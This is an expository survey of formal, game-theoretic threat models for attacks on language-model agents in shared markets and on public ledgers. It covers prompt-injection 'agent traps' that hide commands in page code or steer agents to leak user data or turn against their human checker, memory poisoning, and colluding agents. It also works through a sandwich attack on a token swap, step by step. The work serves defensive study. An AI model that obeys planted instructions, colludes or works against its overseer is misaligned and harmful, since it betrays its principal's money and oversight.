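# Formal Threat Models for Attacks on AI Agents in Shared Markets and Environments

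## Agents, shared environments and the parts of a threat model

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and chooses actions such as payments, trades, messages or calls to other software. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Everything the model reads before it acts is its context: the principal's instructions, the history of the task, notes saved from earlier sessions, the results that tools return, and messages from other parties. The model receives all of this as text, and much of it comes from people the principal has never met, some of whom gain if the agent chooses badly.

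Attackers can reach the agent because it works in a shared environment, meaning a market, website, ledger or other system whose state several parties can read and change. For example, a seller can rewrite a listing that the next agent will read, or a trader can buy a token and raise the price for the next buyer. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce, that software has spent money without a human at the keyboard for decades. In their view, the new element is the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, unvetted tools and attacks written in ordinary language.

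By late 2026 agents were placing real orders, though not many. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a fraud-prevention company, reports that agent orders on the company's own merchant network between 26 and 30 November were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Even so large a multiple can mean few orders if the base was tiny. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, and in the week of 23 November four in five agent orders went through the store's ordinary pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times figure of $20 million in agent orders over the same long weekend through Link, the wallet of the payment processor Stripe. Stripe's total for that weekend a year earlier was $40 billion, some two thousand times as much. iProUP's *Récord de compras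 con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. That would make the average agent purchase half the normal size, while Forter's figures make it more than double, so the two must be counting different things. The sums are smaller still on public ledgers, where Coin Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites a count by the data firm Allium of 68.3 million agent payments in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in all, or about five cents each.

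### A purchase and a swap

A user might ask an agent to buy noise-cancelling headphones for no more than $200, delivered within a week. The agent then searches several shops, reads listings and reviews, perhaps exchanges messages with a seller, and pays.

How much a hostile seller can take depends partly on what the agent may do without asking. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 1 it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and a human approves exceptions. At Level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically. At Level 3 humans set goals and constraints and leave the rest to the agent. The survey mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3, but consumer products sit lower. According to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), a Polish trade-press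 article, the ChatGPT Wallet that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 makes the user confirm every purchase. Walmart's announced agent profiles also ask for approval by default, but a customer can let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200.

The second agent's principal wants it to swap $10,000 worth of one digital token for another on an exchange that runs on a public ledger. The ledger is a record that many computers keep in common. Anyone can read it, and it grows only by adding entries at the end. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses that nobody can roll back a finalised entry without violating the assumptions that hold the ledger together. The principal therefore cannot dispute a mistaken swap the way a shopper can dispute a card payment.

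Before the agent's signed transaction enters the ledger, it waits in a queue of pending transactions, the mempool, until whoever assembles the next batch of entries picks it up. If the mempool is public, strangers can read the trade before it happens and submit their own trades to run before or after it.

They have a reason to because of how the exchange sets its price. An automated market maker is a contract on the ledger that holds reserves of two tokens and computes the price from those reserves by a formula. Each purchase reduces one reserve and increases the other, which makes the next purchase of the same token more expensive. The price our agent gets therefore depends on which trades execute before its own, so whoever controls that order can profit from it. The largest gain available this way is called maximal extractable value (MEV). The agent's main protection within the transaction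 is a slippage limit, the worst price it will accept before the trade cancels.

### Six things to write down

We can't say whether a shopping agent is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this in six parts. In the table below, the attacker is a seller with one listing on a marketplace that the headphone agent searches. The sums of money are invented for illustration.

| Part | What it settles | The headphone purchase |
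|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Whose loss, and of what, counts as harm | The user's money and address; a purchase that fits the request |
| Capabilities | What the attacker can read, write and do | Writes its own listing, sets its price, answers the agent's messages. Cannot touch other listings, the user's instructions or the wallet |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the agent and its principal | Which models shopping agents commonly run on, and how they react to trial listings. Not this user's spending cap |
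| Goal | What the attacker wants | Profit on each pair it sells |
| Budget | What the attacker can spend | One seller account and $500 of trial runs |
| Success condition | The test for whether an attack worked | The agent buys the seller's pair although it had found a pair that met the request for at least $20 less |

Each entry is a choice, and changing it changes the problem. The first row names the user's money because the user may well bear the loss. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* notes that Target has changed its terms so that whatever an agent buys for a shopper counts as authorised by that shopper. If a retailer refunded every bad purchase, the first row would have to be different. If the seller could also buy five hundred fake reviews, the capabilities entry would have to include them, and a defence that inspects only the seller's listing would miss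 the reviews.

The attacker's goal and the success condition serve different purposes in a threat model. The goal is used to predict what the attacker will do. A seller who wants profit gives up once winning a sale by trickery costs more than the sale earns, so a defender can stop that seller by making the trick expensive enough. This would not stop an attacker who wants to do damage. The success condition defines what the defender counts as a successful attack, so reported attack rates depend on it. On WASP, a test suite for web-browsing agents, simple instructions planted in web content partly took over the agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the same attacks on the same agents achieved the attackers' full aim far less often.

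Once the six parts are fixed, a defence consists of a change to the system and a claim about it. Suppose the wallet enforces the $200 cap in ordinary code, outside the language model. Then, provided the code is correct, no text on any page can make a single purchase cost more than $200. This small theorem holds however easily the model is fooled, but if the cap applies per purchase rather than per month, ten bad purchases can still cost $2,000. Nor does the cap stop the seller in the table, who wants only to sell a $170 pair in place of a $150 one, since both prices are below $200.

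### Strategy, best response, equilibrium

The seller and the agent's builder adapt to each other. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a player's choice, or the odds of each choice, in every situation the player might face. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best result, given what the others do. Suppose the agent's strategy is to buy the cheapest pair with at least four stars, and the seller can buy reviews. The seller's best response is to buy just enough reviews to reach four stars and then price a cent below the cheapest competing pair that qualifies, as long as that leaves a profit. Undercutting a rival is ordinary trade and faking reviews is fraud, but a best response can include both, so the threat model has to distinguish them.

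The agent's designers might now do better to ignore stars and look at return rates, and sellers would then adapt to that. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, at which this cycle stops because each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the buyer. The agent may overpay a little every time because checking more would cost more than it saves.

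The textbook definition of equilibrium assumes that working out a strategy takes no time or resources. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) points to an alternative from Halpern and Pass, the computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to a different algorithm when payoffs are reduced for the computation each algorithm uses. This definition is more natural for an agent that spends time and money on every extra page it reads.

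### Lists of attacks and models of attacks

Much of the writing on agent security so far takes the form of taxonomies, which sort attacks into kinds. A formal model specifies the states a system can be in, the moves and information open to each party, and what each gains or loses, precisely enough to prove or refute statements about them. A taxonomy can record that a seller may mislead the agent with biased wording, but establishing whether a seller who controls one listing can raise the agent's expected cost by more than $5 requires a formal model.

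Mao and colleagues sort threats along five dimensions: agent integrity (whether someone has corrupted the agent's decisions), transaction authorization (whether its payments stay within what the principal allowed), trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. Their more original contribution is a set of 12 "cross-layer" attack vectors. To find them, they split an agent system into layers (reasoning, tools, custody of keys, protocols between agents, settlement, price feeds, identity and compliance) and checked, for each ordered pair, whether a break-in at the first layer could do harm at the second while bypassing the second's own defences. In a prompt-to-transaction attack, for instance, text that the agent reads leads to a payment. Tool-to-reasoning, oracle-to-position (an oracle feeds outside data such as prices to a ledger) and identity-to-market attacks follow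 the same pattern.

The survey separates direct evidence, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment, from support by analogy. It marks three of the 12 vectors as more speculative: collusion-to-escrow, model-to-authorization and regulation-to-integrity. Two people also independently classified a sample of 30 entries. On the 17 that both had fully labelled, they agreed well beyond chance (κ of 0.85 for the layer where an attack starts and 0.83 for the layer where it lands). This is decent evidence that different readers understand the categories the same way, but it doesn't show how often an attack works or how much the victim loses.

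A second list follows the agent's own cycle of operation. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper, define a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They name six types by target:

- Content injection traps target perception, by hiding commands where software reads and people do not look, such as comments in a page's code.
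- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning. They give no command and tilt the wording, as a listing thick with authoritative praise would.
- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning, for example through false records in a document collection that the agent searches.
- Behavioural control traps target action, with explicit orders to do something such as send the user's data elsewhere. (Text that a model follows as if it were a genuine instruction is prompt injection, which several of the six types use.)
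- Systemic traps target many agents at once, say with a signal that sends them all after the same scarce stock.
- Human-in-the-loop traps turn the agent against the person who is supposed to check it.

The paper calls the last two types more theoretical than the others. Franklin goes further in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, saying that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, since a laboratory demonstration is a low standard to meet, but the paper's more cautious description is the better guide to how much is known.

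Lists like these help show what a model has left out. The seller in the table can write a listing and answer messages, but none of the six rows covers an agent that saves a line from the listing to its long-term memory and acts on it a month later, when the user wants a camera. Mao and colleagues and the DeepMind group both discuss that case at length. A proof about the headphone purchase as the table describes it would not cover that case, because a proof applies only to the attackers its model describes.

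A list of attacks does not measure how much risk they pose. Franklin and colleagues collect success rates from many experiments. In one, hidden text altered 15–29% of page summaries. In another, planted messages made agents leak banking details about 20% of the time, and in a third, web agents gave up files and passwords in more than 80% of attempts. Because the experiments differ in their agents, attackers and definitions of success, these rates cannot be averaged, ranked or used to estimate the risk to a particular shopping agent. Franklin and colleagues also concede that their categories overlap, so counting attacks by type would count some of them twice.

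The token swap shows the same gap in practice. Mao and colleagues advise agents to set slippage limits carefully, because a loose limit leaves room for an attacker and a tight one makes too many trades fail in a volatile market. This advice is sound, but it does not give a specific limit. Choosing one requires specifying the reserves, the trade size, the fees and what the attacker can do with the queue, then computing the largest loss at each limit.

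That is feasible for the swap because an exchange contract follows fixed rules, but the central difficulty in Schroeder de Witt's research agenda is that conversation does not. He defines multi-agent security as the study of threats that arise or grow when agents interact, either directly or by changing a shared environment, and of the defences against those threats. He argues that securing each agent separately is not enough, because agents that look harmless individually can still collude or coordinate an attack. Older disciplines each cover part of the problem. Cryptographers have long been able to build secure protocols for parties who distrust one another, but he writes that it is still unknown how much performance is lost by securing agents that talk freely in natural language. Such agents are useful because they can talk freely. A seller could not persuade a headphone agent that accepted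 only a price, a model number and a delivery date, but that agent also could not ask whether the ear pads fit over glasses.

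## Writing an attack as a game: states, channels, gains and losses

When several parties act over time and each sees only part of the situation, the usual formal model is the partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by seven ingredients, shown here with the headphone purchase:

- A finite set of players. In the simplest case these are the buying agent and one seller.
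- A finite set of states S. A state records everything that affects what happens next, such as prices, stock, reviews, the wallet's balance and orders already placed.
- A starting distribution b₀, which gives the odds of each state at the outset.
- A set of actions Aᵢ for each player i. The agent can search, open a listing, send a message or pay. The seller can edit its listing, change its price or reply.
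- A set of observations Oᵢ for each player. The agent sees search results but not the seller's costs.
- A transition rule P(s′, o | s, a), the probability that the players' joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and gives them the observations o.
- A payoff Rᵢ(s, a) for each player.

At each stage, all players act at once, and each then receives a payoff and an observation. No player sees the state, so each acts on its own history of observations and actions. A policy is a strategy based on that history, and Vᵢ is player i's expected total payoff given everyone's policies. *SOM* (2026), which describes a method for helping language-model agents predict their opponents, uses essentially the same definition.

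The game has to include a hostile seller as a player, rather than treat misleading listings as noise. Without the seller, the game has only one player and becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty in which false readings arrive with fixed probabilities. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, point out that fixed probabilities cannot represent an attacker who chooses what the agent sees. If 2% of listings show a wrong delivery date by accident, the agent can trust all dates slightly less. But a hostile seller can show the wrong date only on orders that the buyer cannot return.

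### Where each channel enters

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a language-model agent in a form that fits this game:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here p is the principal's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of the agent's actions so far and what it observed after each, and Mₜ is the memory it keeps between tasks. The language model f turns these into probabilities for the next action, from which the agent draws aₜ. A second function, h, takes the current state of the environment and the action and returns a new state and a new observation. In game terms, f is the policy, the context is the history and h is the transition rule. Siu and colleagues include only one player's action in h, the agent's, and leave everything else to chance. In a shared market, h must also depend on the other players' actions.

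An attacker can interfere at several points in this loop. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn by trial and error, and divides each step into four exchanges: the environment takes on a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker may be able to replace any of the four, but only with options from a feasible set, which can depend on what has happened so far. Our seller's feasible set contains every wording and price for its own listing, but no changes to other sellers' listings.

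For language-model agents in markets, the channels correspond to terms in the following way:

| Channel | Term the attacker alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction order | The state in which the agent's action takes effect | Another trade runs first, so the same swap gets a worse price |
| Ordinary market actions | The state, through the attacker's own part of the joint action | A trader buys all the cheap pairs before the agent searches |
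| Messages and retrieved context | The observation, and with it every later Tr | A listing gives a false delivery date |
| Memory | M, in this task and later ones | A saved note says that a certain shop needs no checking |
| Identity | The set of players, as the agent perceives it | One seller runs five shops that seem to compete |

An attacker who can remove the swap from the queue changes the action itself, because the environment never receives the trade the agent sent. Reward attacks matter for agents that keep learning while in use, and for agents that sell work if someone can corrupt the evaluator that approves payment.

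Published threat models often cover one row of the table. In *AgentSys* (2026), the attacker may influence any observation that a tool returns, but cannot change how the tool runs or how the environment changes state. *Evo-Attacker* (2026) adds a budget, letting the attacker replace at most B tool results over the whole task. The attacker sees one agent's requests to its tools and their replies, but none of the messages between agents, and its goal is to make the system fail.

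### Gain, loss, cost and the honest baseline

We measure an attack against the honest baseline, which is the set of policies that all players follow when nobody attacks. The victim's loss is its expected payoff under the baseline minus its expected payoff under attack. The attacker's gain is the rise in its own payoff before expenses. The attack cost is what the attacker spends to bring the attack about, and its net gain is its gain minus this cost.

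The choice of baseline determines what counts as harm. If the baseline leaves our seller out of the market, an honest price cut to $149 that takes a sale from another shop looks like an attack on that shop. A baseline in which the seller competes with a truthful listing avoids this.

Suppose the user values a suitable pair of headphones at $200, and an agent that nobody attacks buys one for $150. The user is then $50 better off. Here are three attacks on that purchase, with invented figures:

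| Attack | User's loss | Attacker's gain | Attack cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller with fake reviews sells an equally good pair for $170, at a $40 margin | $20 | $40 | $5 | $35 |
| A thief takes $200 for a pair that never ships | $250 | $200 | $10 | $190 |
| A saboteur makes the agent send the $150 pair to a dead address, with no refund | $200 | $0 | $10 | −$10 |

The seller gains more than the user loses because part of the gain comes from the honest shop that missed a sale. The thief gains less than the user loses because the user also goes without headphones. The saboteur loses money, so a model that predicts attacks from profit would leave the saboteur out, even though the saboteur's victim loses ten times as much as the seller's.

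The griefing factor is one way to account for such attackers. *PREStO* (2019), a framework for assessing how ledgers reach agreement, defines it as the victim's loss divided by the attacker's loss, both relative to a baseline in which everyone follows the default strategy. The saboteur's griefing factor is 20. The factor is infinite for any attack in which the attacker loses nothing, so it cannot rank the seller against the thief.

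Some sabotage is profitable once the model includes the attacker's other interests. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) analyses an attacker on the Lightning Network, a payment network built on Bitcoin, who ties up a competitor's capacity to take its payments and the fees on them. Under the network's usual contracts, this attacker pays no penalty and so never loses money. The paper proposes a penalty that grows with the sum locked up and how long it stays locked, and the attacker loses money once the penalty exceeds the fees. Similarly, a competing shop that expected $60 of extra profit from our user's bad experience would net $50 from the dead-address trick.

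These outside gains can be hard to foresee. *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) argues for counting gains and losses outside the ledger under study. It gives the example of an attacker on Ethereum who ended up with 3.6 million tokens on Ethereum Classic, a separate ledger that kept the original history. The tokens were worth about $2.2 million, and a model of Ethereum alone would have left them out.

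Researchers who study ledgers have formalised both gain and loss. Mazorra, Reynolds and Daza (2022), in *Price of MEV*, define a trader's extractable value as the largest increase in its own balance that it can obtain using the transactions it can see in the queue and those it can write itself. This measures gain relative to doing nothing. The definition treats the trader's spending on faster connections or better software as a separate, external cost. *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (2023) instead measures the most that adversaries can make a chosen set of contracts lose, both for attackers with fixed wealth and for attackers with unlimited capital. It notes that flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, make the second kind of attacker quite realistic.

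The two measures can differ widely. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) discusses an alternative definition that subtracts from the contracts' loss whatever ends up at addresses the attacker does not control. If an attack drains $1,000 from a contract and $900 of it goes to bystanders, the loss is $1,000 but the alternative definition gives $100. The contract's users care about the $1,000, but the $100 is a better guide to whether anyone would attempt the attack.

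### Which analysis suits which attacker

Suppose our agent can either pay at once or first check the seller and the delivery address. Checking costs the user $10 in time and fees, and it stops both the thief and the saboteur. How often the agent should check depends on what we assume about the attacker, and game theory has four standard ways to set up the problem.

In minimax analysis, the defender picks the policy with the best worst case, which *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines as the lowest expected reward over all the opponent's policies. Paying at once can lose the user $200, whereas checking always gains the user $40, so the agent should always check. This analysis is right for a saboteur, who wants the user to lose, and reasonable when the principal could not survive a single bad outcome. For other attackers it is pessimistic, and the user pays $10 to check every purchase,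 including those from honest shops.

Nash analysis assumes that each side responds as well as it can to the other. If the agent always checked, the thief would stay away and the checks would be wasted, but if it never checked, the thief would always attack. The thief spends $10 for a chance at $200, so it breaks even when 5% of purchases go unchecked. The agent saves $10 by skipping a check but loses $250 if the thief attacks that purchase, so it breaks even when the thief attacks 4% of the time. At equilibrium the agent therefore checks 95% of purchases and the thief attacks 4% of them, which leaves the user with $40 on average. This approach suits a thief who cannot inspect the agent beforehand, or a rival seller who keeps adjusting its prices and wording, provided the rival's payoff includes its outside interests. It would be a mistake against a saboteur, who would attack this agent every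 time and reduce the user's average to $30.50.

The two approaches agree when the players' interests are directly opposed. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove this for observation attacks in which both sides remember everything they have seen and done. For a given starting distribution, the policies that are best in the worst case are exactly those that belong to some Nash equilibrium. They also give a game in which no policy, even one with full memory, is best from every starting state, so the best policy can depend on the starting distribution.

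In a Bayesian analysis, the agent knows only the odds of facing each kind of seller. If one seller in a hundred is a saboteur and the rest are honest, paying at once gives the user $48 on average, which is more than checking gives. Checking is better only when more than one seller in twenty is a saboteur. This analysis suits an open marketplace where rivals, thieves and honest shops look alike. Its weakness is that the odds usually come from past data, and an agent that stops checking may attract more thieves than the data showed.

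In a Stackelberg analysis, one side commits to a policy first, and the other observes it and responds. This suits a thief who can buy the same agent and test it at home. In our example, a principal who can credibly commit to checking slightly more than 95% of purchases deters that thief. McMahan and colleagues argue that defence in general has this form. They also find that the attacker's problem is easier to solve. Against a fixed victim, it is an ordinary planning problem that standard algorithms solve in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the victim's policy. When the attacker can alter observations, which is the main worry for an agent that reads web pages, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

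### Choosing the agent is also a move

A principal chooses an agent's model, prompt and tools knowing that other principals are doing the same, although so far we have treated the agent's design as the defender's problem alone. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) traces this idea to earlier work by Tennenholtz and by Kalai and colleagues on the designers of programs that can read each other's code. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI agents. Each player in their game is a principal, and each action is an agent to deploy. The payoff is what the principal can expect once the chosen agents interact, less the cost of building and running them, so the game represents the whole interaction only as a table of payoffs.

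In their example, two principals send agents to bargain over a contract. Player 1 chooses between an expensive model, E1, and a cheap one, C1. Player 2 has the same choice, E2 or C2, and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Player i receives αᵢS − cᵢ, where S is the total value the deal creates, αᵢ is the player's share of it and cᵢ is the cost of its agent. Better models raise S. The tool raises S a little and shifts the shares towards Player 2. This gives the following payoffs, with Player 1's first:

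| Player 2's agent | Player 1 uses E1 | Player 1 uses C1 |
|---|---|---|
| E2, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| C2, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| E2 with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| C2 with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model, and Player 2 does better with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where each gets 3.90. Both would prefer the top left cell, with two expensive models and no tool, although Player 1 would gain only 0.01.

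The tool causes most of the loss. When both players use cheap models, it raises Player 2's payoff by 0.05 and lowers Player 1's by 0.72. By the definitions above, with "no tool" as the baseline, using the tool is an attack with a tiny gain and a large loss, even though Player 2 has only looked up some prices. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a platform could forbid the tool, which would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. Their parameters are invented, so the example proves that such an equilibrium can exist but doesn't show how common it is.

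Simulations provide some evidence on this. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) took payoffs from 80,100 simulated games among 13 language models and computed what happens when one more model becomes available. Two players, Alice and Bob, choose models, and a regulator chooses the market rules, for instance to make the outcome as fair as possible. In one bargaining case, Alice and Bob start with payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it and fairness would fall, so the regulator changes the rules. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira et al. call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

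Over more than 50,000 such comparisons, the effect accounted for up to about 30% of the cases in which one player gained and the other lost. Letting the regulator also ban one model did not reliably reduce this rate, and in bargaining under a fairness goal the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. This counts against treating a ban as a safe remedy, but the simulated regulator, unlike any real one, knows every payoff and chooses the rules again after each release. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that the effect has occurred in a deployed market.

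### What has to be fixed in advance

All of these calculations start from a list of possible actions, and even a short list leads to a very large number of plans. A player with two actions and two possible observations has 8 complete plans for two stages, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. In a test of this size, Bernstein and colleagues' exhaustive search ran out of memory after three stages, and their improved method completed four. Kaplowitz and colleagues have since handled a simple Atari game while looking 12 steps ahead. But an agent that can write any 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible actions at a single step.

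A common response is to list larger objects, such as whole prompts, as the moves. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), attacker and defender each choose a prompt, and the game is at equilibrium when neither gains by changing their own prompt. For one-shot games in which language models instruct the players, *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves that the overall equilibrium outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. That result still assumes a known list of moves in the original game. If the analyst instead lists 50 hostile prompts, the equilibrium covers only those 50, but a real attacker can write others.

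The formalism also requires a fixed payoff for each player. For the principal, this mostly means recording enough in the state. Siu and colleagues stress that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. Paying $170 for headphones is fine if the user asked for that brand, so the state has to include the request as well as the purchase. The assumption is more doubtful for the agent. The formula for f doesn't include a payoff, and experiments are needed to test whether language models act as if they had a stable one.

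Finally, the analyst needs to know the transition rule. An automated exchange publishes its rule as code, but a marketplace rarely explains how it ranks listings, and nobody has a formula for how a seller will answer a question. Not knowing the rule hurts the defender more than the attacker. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker who does not know the rule can learn a good attack through repeated trials against victims that keep the same policy, while a defender who wants a proof needs the rule, or at least limits on it.

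That rule includes the timing of moves. In Bernstein and colleagues' model, all players move at once. In Siu and colleagues' model, each action finishes before the next begins. In Mazorra and colleagues' model, traders can act at any moment and see one another's moves after a network delay. The token swap is closest to Mazorra and colleagues' model, because other traders can read the swap and respond while it waits in the queue.

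## Attacks that control the order of transactions

Whoever assembles the next block (a batch of ledger entries) decides whether our agent's swap runs and which trades run before and after it. *A theoretical basis for MEV* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2023) provides the two things we need to put a value on this power: a list of the transactions the attacker can place in the block, and a way to compute how much richer each possible block would make the attacker.

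### From a contract to a number

The model treats a contract as a transition system. A state S records what every wallet holds and the contract's own data, and each valid transaction leads from one state to exactly one next state. An invalid transaction changes nothing, so every sequence of transactions has a definite result.

A wallet's wealth is the sum, over all token types, of the number of tokens it holds multiplied by the price of that type. Prices stay fixed because the definition covers a single block. If a group of attackers M runs a sequence Y from state S, the group's gain γ_M(S, Y) is its wealth afterwards minus its wealth before.

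The list of available transactions takes more care. Let X be the set of pending transactions. Bartoletti and Zunino write κ_M(X) for every transaction that M can deduce from X together with its own keys. M can copy a pending transaction or reuse any data inside it, but it cannot forge a signature or reverse a hash, which is a short code that is easy to compute from some data and infeasible to undo. Several axioms constrain κ. For example, adding members or pending transactions never shrinks it, and if two groups with no member in common can both produce a transaction, then anyone can. The definition of MEV follows:

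MEV_M(S, X) = max { γ_M(S, Y) : Y is a finite sequence of transactions from κ_M(X) }

Y can be any such sequence, so the maximum covers inserting, dropping and reordering transactions. This maximum exists whenever the total wealth in users' wallets cannot exceed some fixed limit.

A flawed hash lock shows why κ matters. Alice deposits one token and the hash of a secret in a contract, which pays the token to whoever reveals the secret. To get her token back, she sends a signed transaction containing the secret. Anyone can read the secret while the transaction waits in the queue, so an attacker can copy it into a new transaction, sign that transaction with its own key and place it ahead of Alice's. The contract then pays the attacker, whose MEV is one token. The contract also pays out after a deadline, but only with a fresh signature from an outside timekeeper, so κ_M(X) contains no transaction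 that uses that route.

This theft combines Alice's secret with the attacker's signature. Bartoletti and Zunino point out that earlier definitions, including the one by Mazorra and colleagues, let the attacker replay pending transactions unchanged or write new ones from its private knowledge, but not write new ones using information from pending transactions. Those definitions do not cover the attack, because replaying Alice's transaction pays Alice and the attacker can learn her secret only from the queue. A repaired contract records who made the deposit and pays only that person, which reduces the MEV to zero.

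An agent that submits solutions for a bounty faces the same risk, because a rival can copy its answer from the queue. The agent can protect itself with a commit-reveal protocol, in which it posts a hash that binds it to its answer and reveals the answer only after the ledger has recorded the hash.

### Which gains count as an attack

Some of these gains are useful to the market. When a token's price on one exchange differs from its price elsewhere, a trader can profit by buying it where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which brings the prices closer together. This arbitrage needs no pending transaction, so Bartoletti and Zunino define "bad" MEV as the part that depends on the queue of pending transactions, MEV_M(S, X) − MEV_M(S, ∅).

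They admit that this definition leaves out some attacks. If a contract takes bets on an exchange's price, an attacker can place a bet, move the price with a large trade, collect the winnings and trade back. This attack doesn't use the queue, so it doesn't count as bad MEV. The 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract with a programming error, doesn't count either.

The definition also depends on who the attackers are. A bank contract lets Alice withdraw her own deposit, which is a gain for any group that includes Alice but not an attack. On the other hand, a contract that pays anyone except Alice is open to everybody who can create a new account. To separate these cases, Bartoletti and Zunino define universal MEV as a two-move game:

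MEV(S, X) = min over N, max over M ⊆ N and S′, of MEV_M(S′, X)

The honest side first excludes any finite set of identities, leaving the infinite set N. The attacker then picks its identities M from N and freely redistributes the tokens in everyone's wallets, which turns S into S′. In the bank example, the honest side excludes Alice and the other depositors, so the attacker can take nothing. Excluding identities does not protect the other contract, because the attacker can always use new ones. Letting the attacker use everyone's tokens overstates its wealth, but it also prevents a contract from being judged safe only because today's attackers have too few tokens to exploit it.

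In a test on 12 small contracts, five were free of universal MEV, including the bank, the repaired hash lock and a bounty with a commit-reveal protocol. The automated market maker was not, because it allows the sandwich attack.

### A sandwich, step by step

Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B, charges no fees, and sets its price so that the product of the two reserves stays at 1,000,000. Each token is worth $100 elsewhere, so our agent sells 100 B in its $10,000 swap. If nobody interferes, the agent receives 100 × 1,000 / 1,100 = 90.91 A. This is 9.09 A less than it would get at the outside price, because the trade is large relative to the exchange's reserves.

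An attacker who sees the swap in the queue can sell 100 B first and reverse the trade afterwards:

| Step | Trade | Reserves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Front-run | Attacker sells 100 B for 90.91 A | 909.09 A, 1,100 B |
| Victim's swap | Agent sells 100 B for 75.76 A | 833.33 A, 1,200 B |
| Back-run | Attacker sells 90.91 A for 118.03 B | 924.24 A, 1,081.97 B |

The attacker ends up 18.03 B richer, and the agent receives 15.15 A less than it expected.

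A larger front-run would earn more. If the pool holds R of each token, the victim sells v and the attacker front-runs with x, the attacker's profit is v·z / (z + R²), where z = x(x + 2R + v). As x grows, the profit approaches v, the full amount the victim sold. A front-run of 1,000 B would take 75.61 of the agent's 100 B. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a trader on Ethereum swapped 220,000 of one dollar-backed token for another in March 2025 and received about 5,000 after a sandwich attack.

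The slippage limit prevents this by cancelling the swap if the front-run is too large. With a 1% limit the agent accepts no less than 90.00 A, so the largest front-run that still lets the swap through is 5.28 B:

| Slippage limit | Least the agent receives | Largest front-run | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90.45 A | 2.63 B | 0.55 B |
| 1% | 90.00 A | 5.28 B | 1.10 B |
| 5% | 86.36 A | 27.22 B | 5.47 B |
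| 10% | 81.82 A | 56.67 B | 10.89 B |

With these figures, an agent can weigh the most it could lose at each limit against how often that limit would cancel its trade. But the limit is set relative to a quote, so if the attacker has already moved the price when the agent asks for the quote, a limit 1% below it may be far from a fair price.

An attacker can earn more than the simple sandwich yields. The agent's sale leaves the exchange with too much B and too little A, so A is overpriced there and B is underpriced. An attacker that holds A can sell it there until the reserves are back at 1,000 each. With the 1% limit, front-running the agent and then restoring the balance earns $1,000 in total, while only restoring the balance after the agent's sale earns $909. Front-running therefore adds $91, which is exactly what the agent loses. All $1,000 counts as bad MEV, because an attacker could extract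 nothing from this exchange if the queue were empty, but $909 of it costs the agent nothing beyond the price it would have paid anyway. Bad MEV therefore overstates the harm to the agent by a factor of about 11 here.

### Proving that no strategy does better

An attacker needs to find only one profitable transaction sequence, but proving that nobody can take more than $1,000 requires ruling out infinitely many. Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2025), in *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean*, give a method for proving such limits and check their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step.

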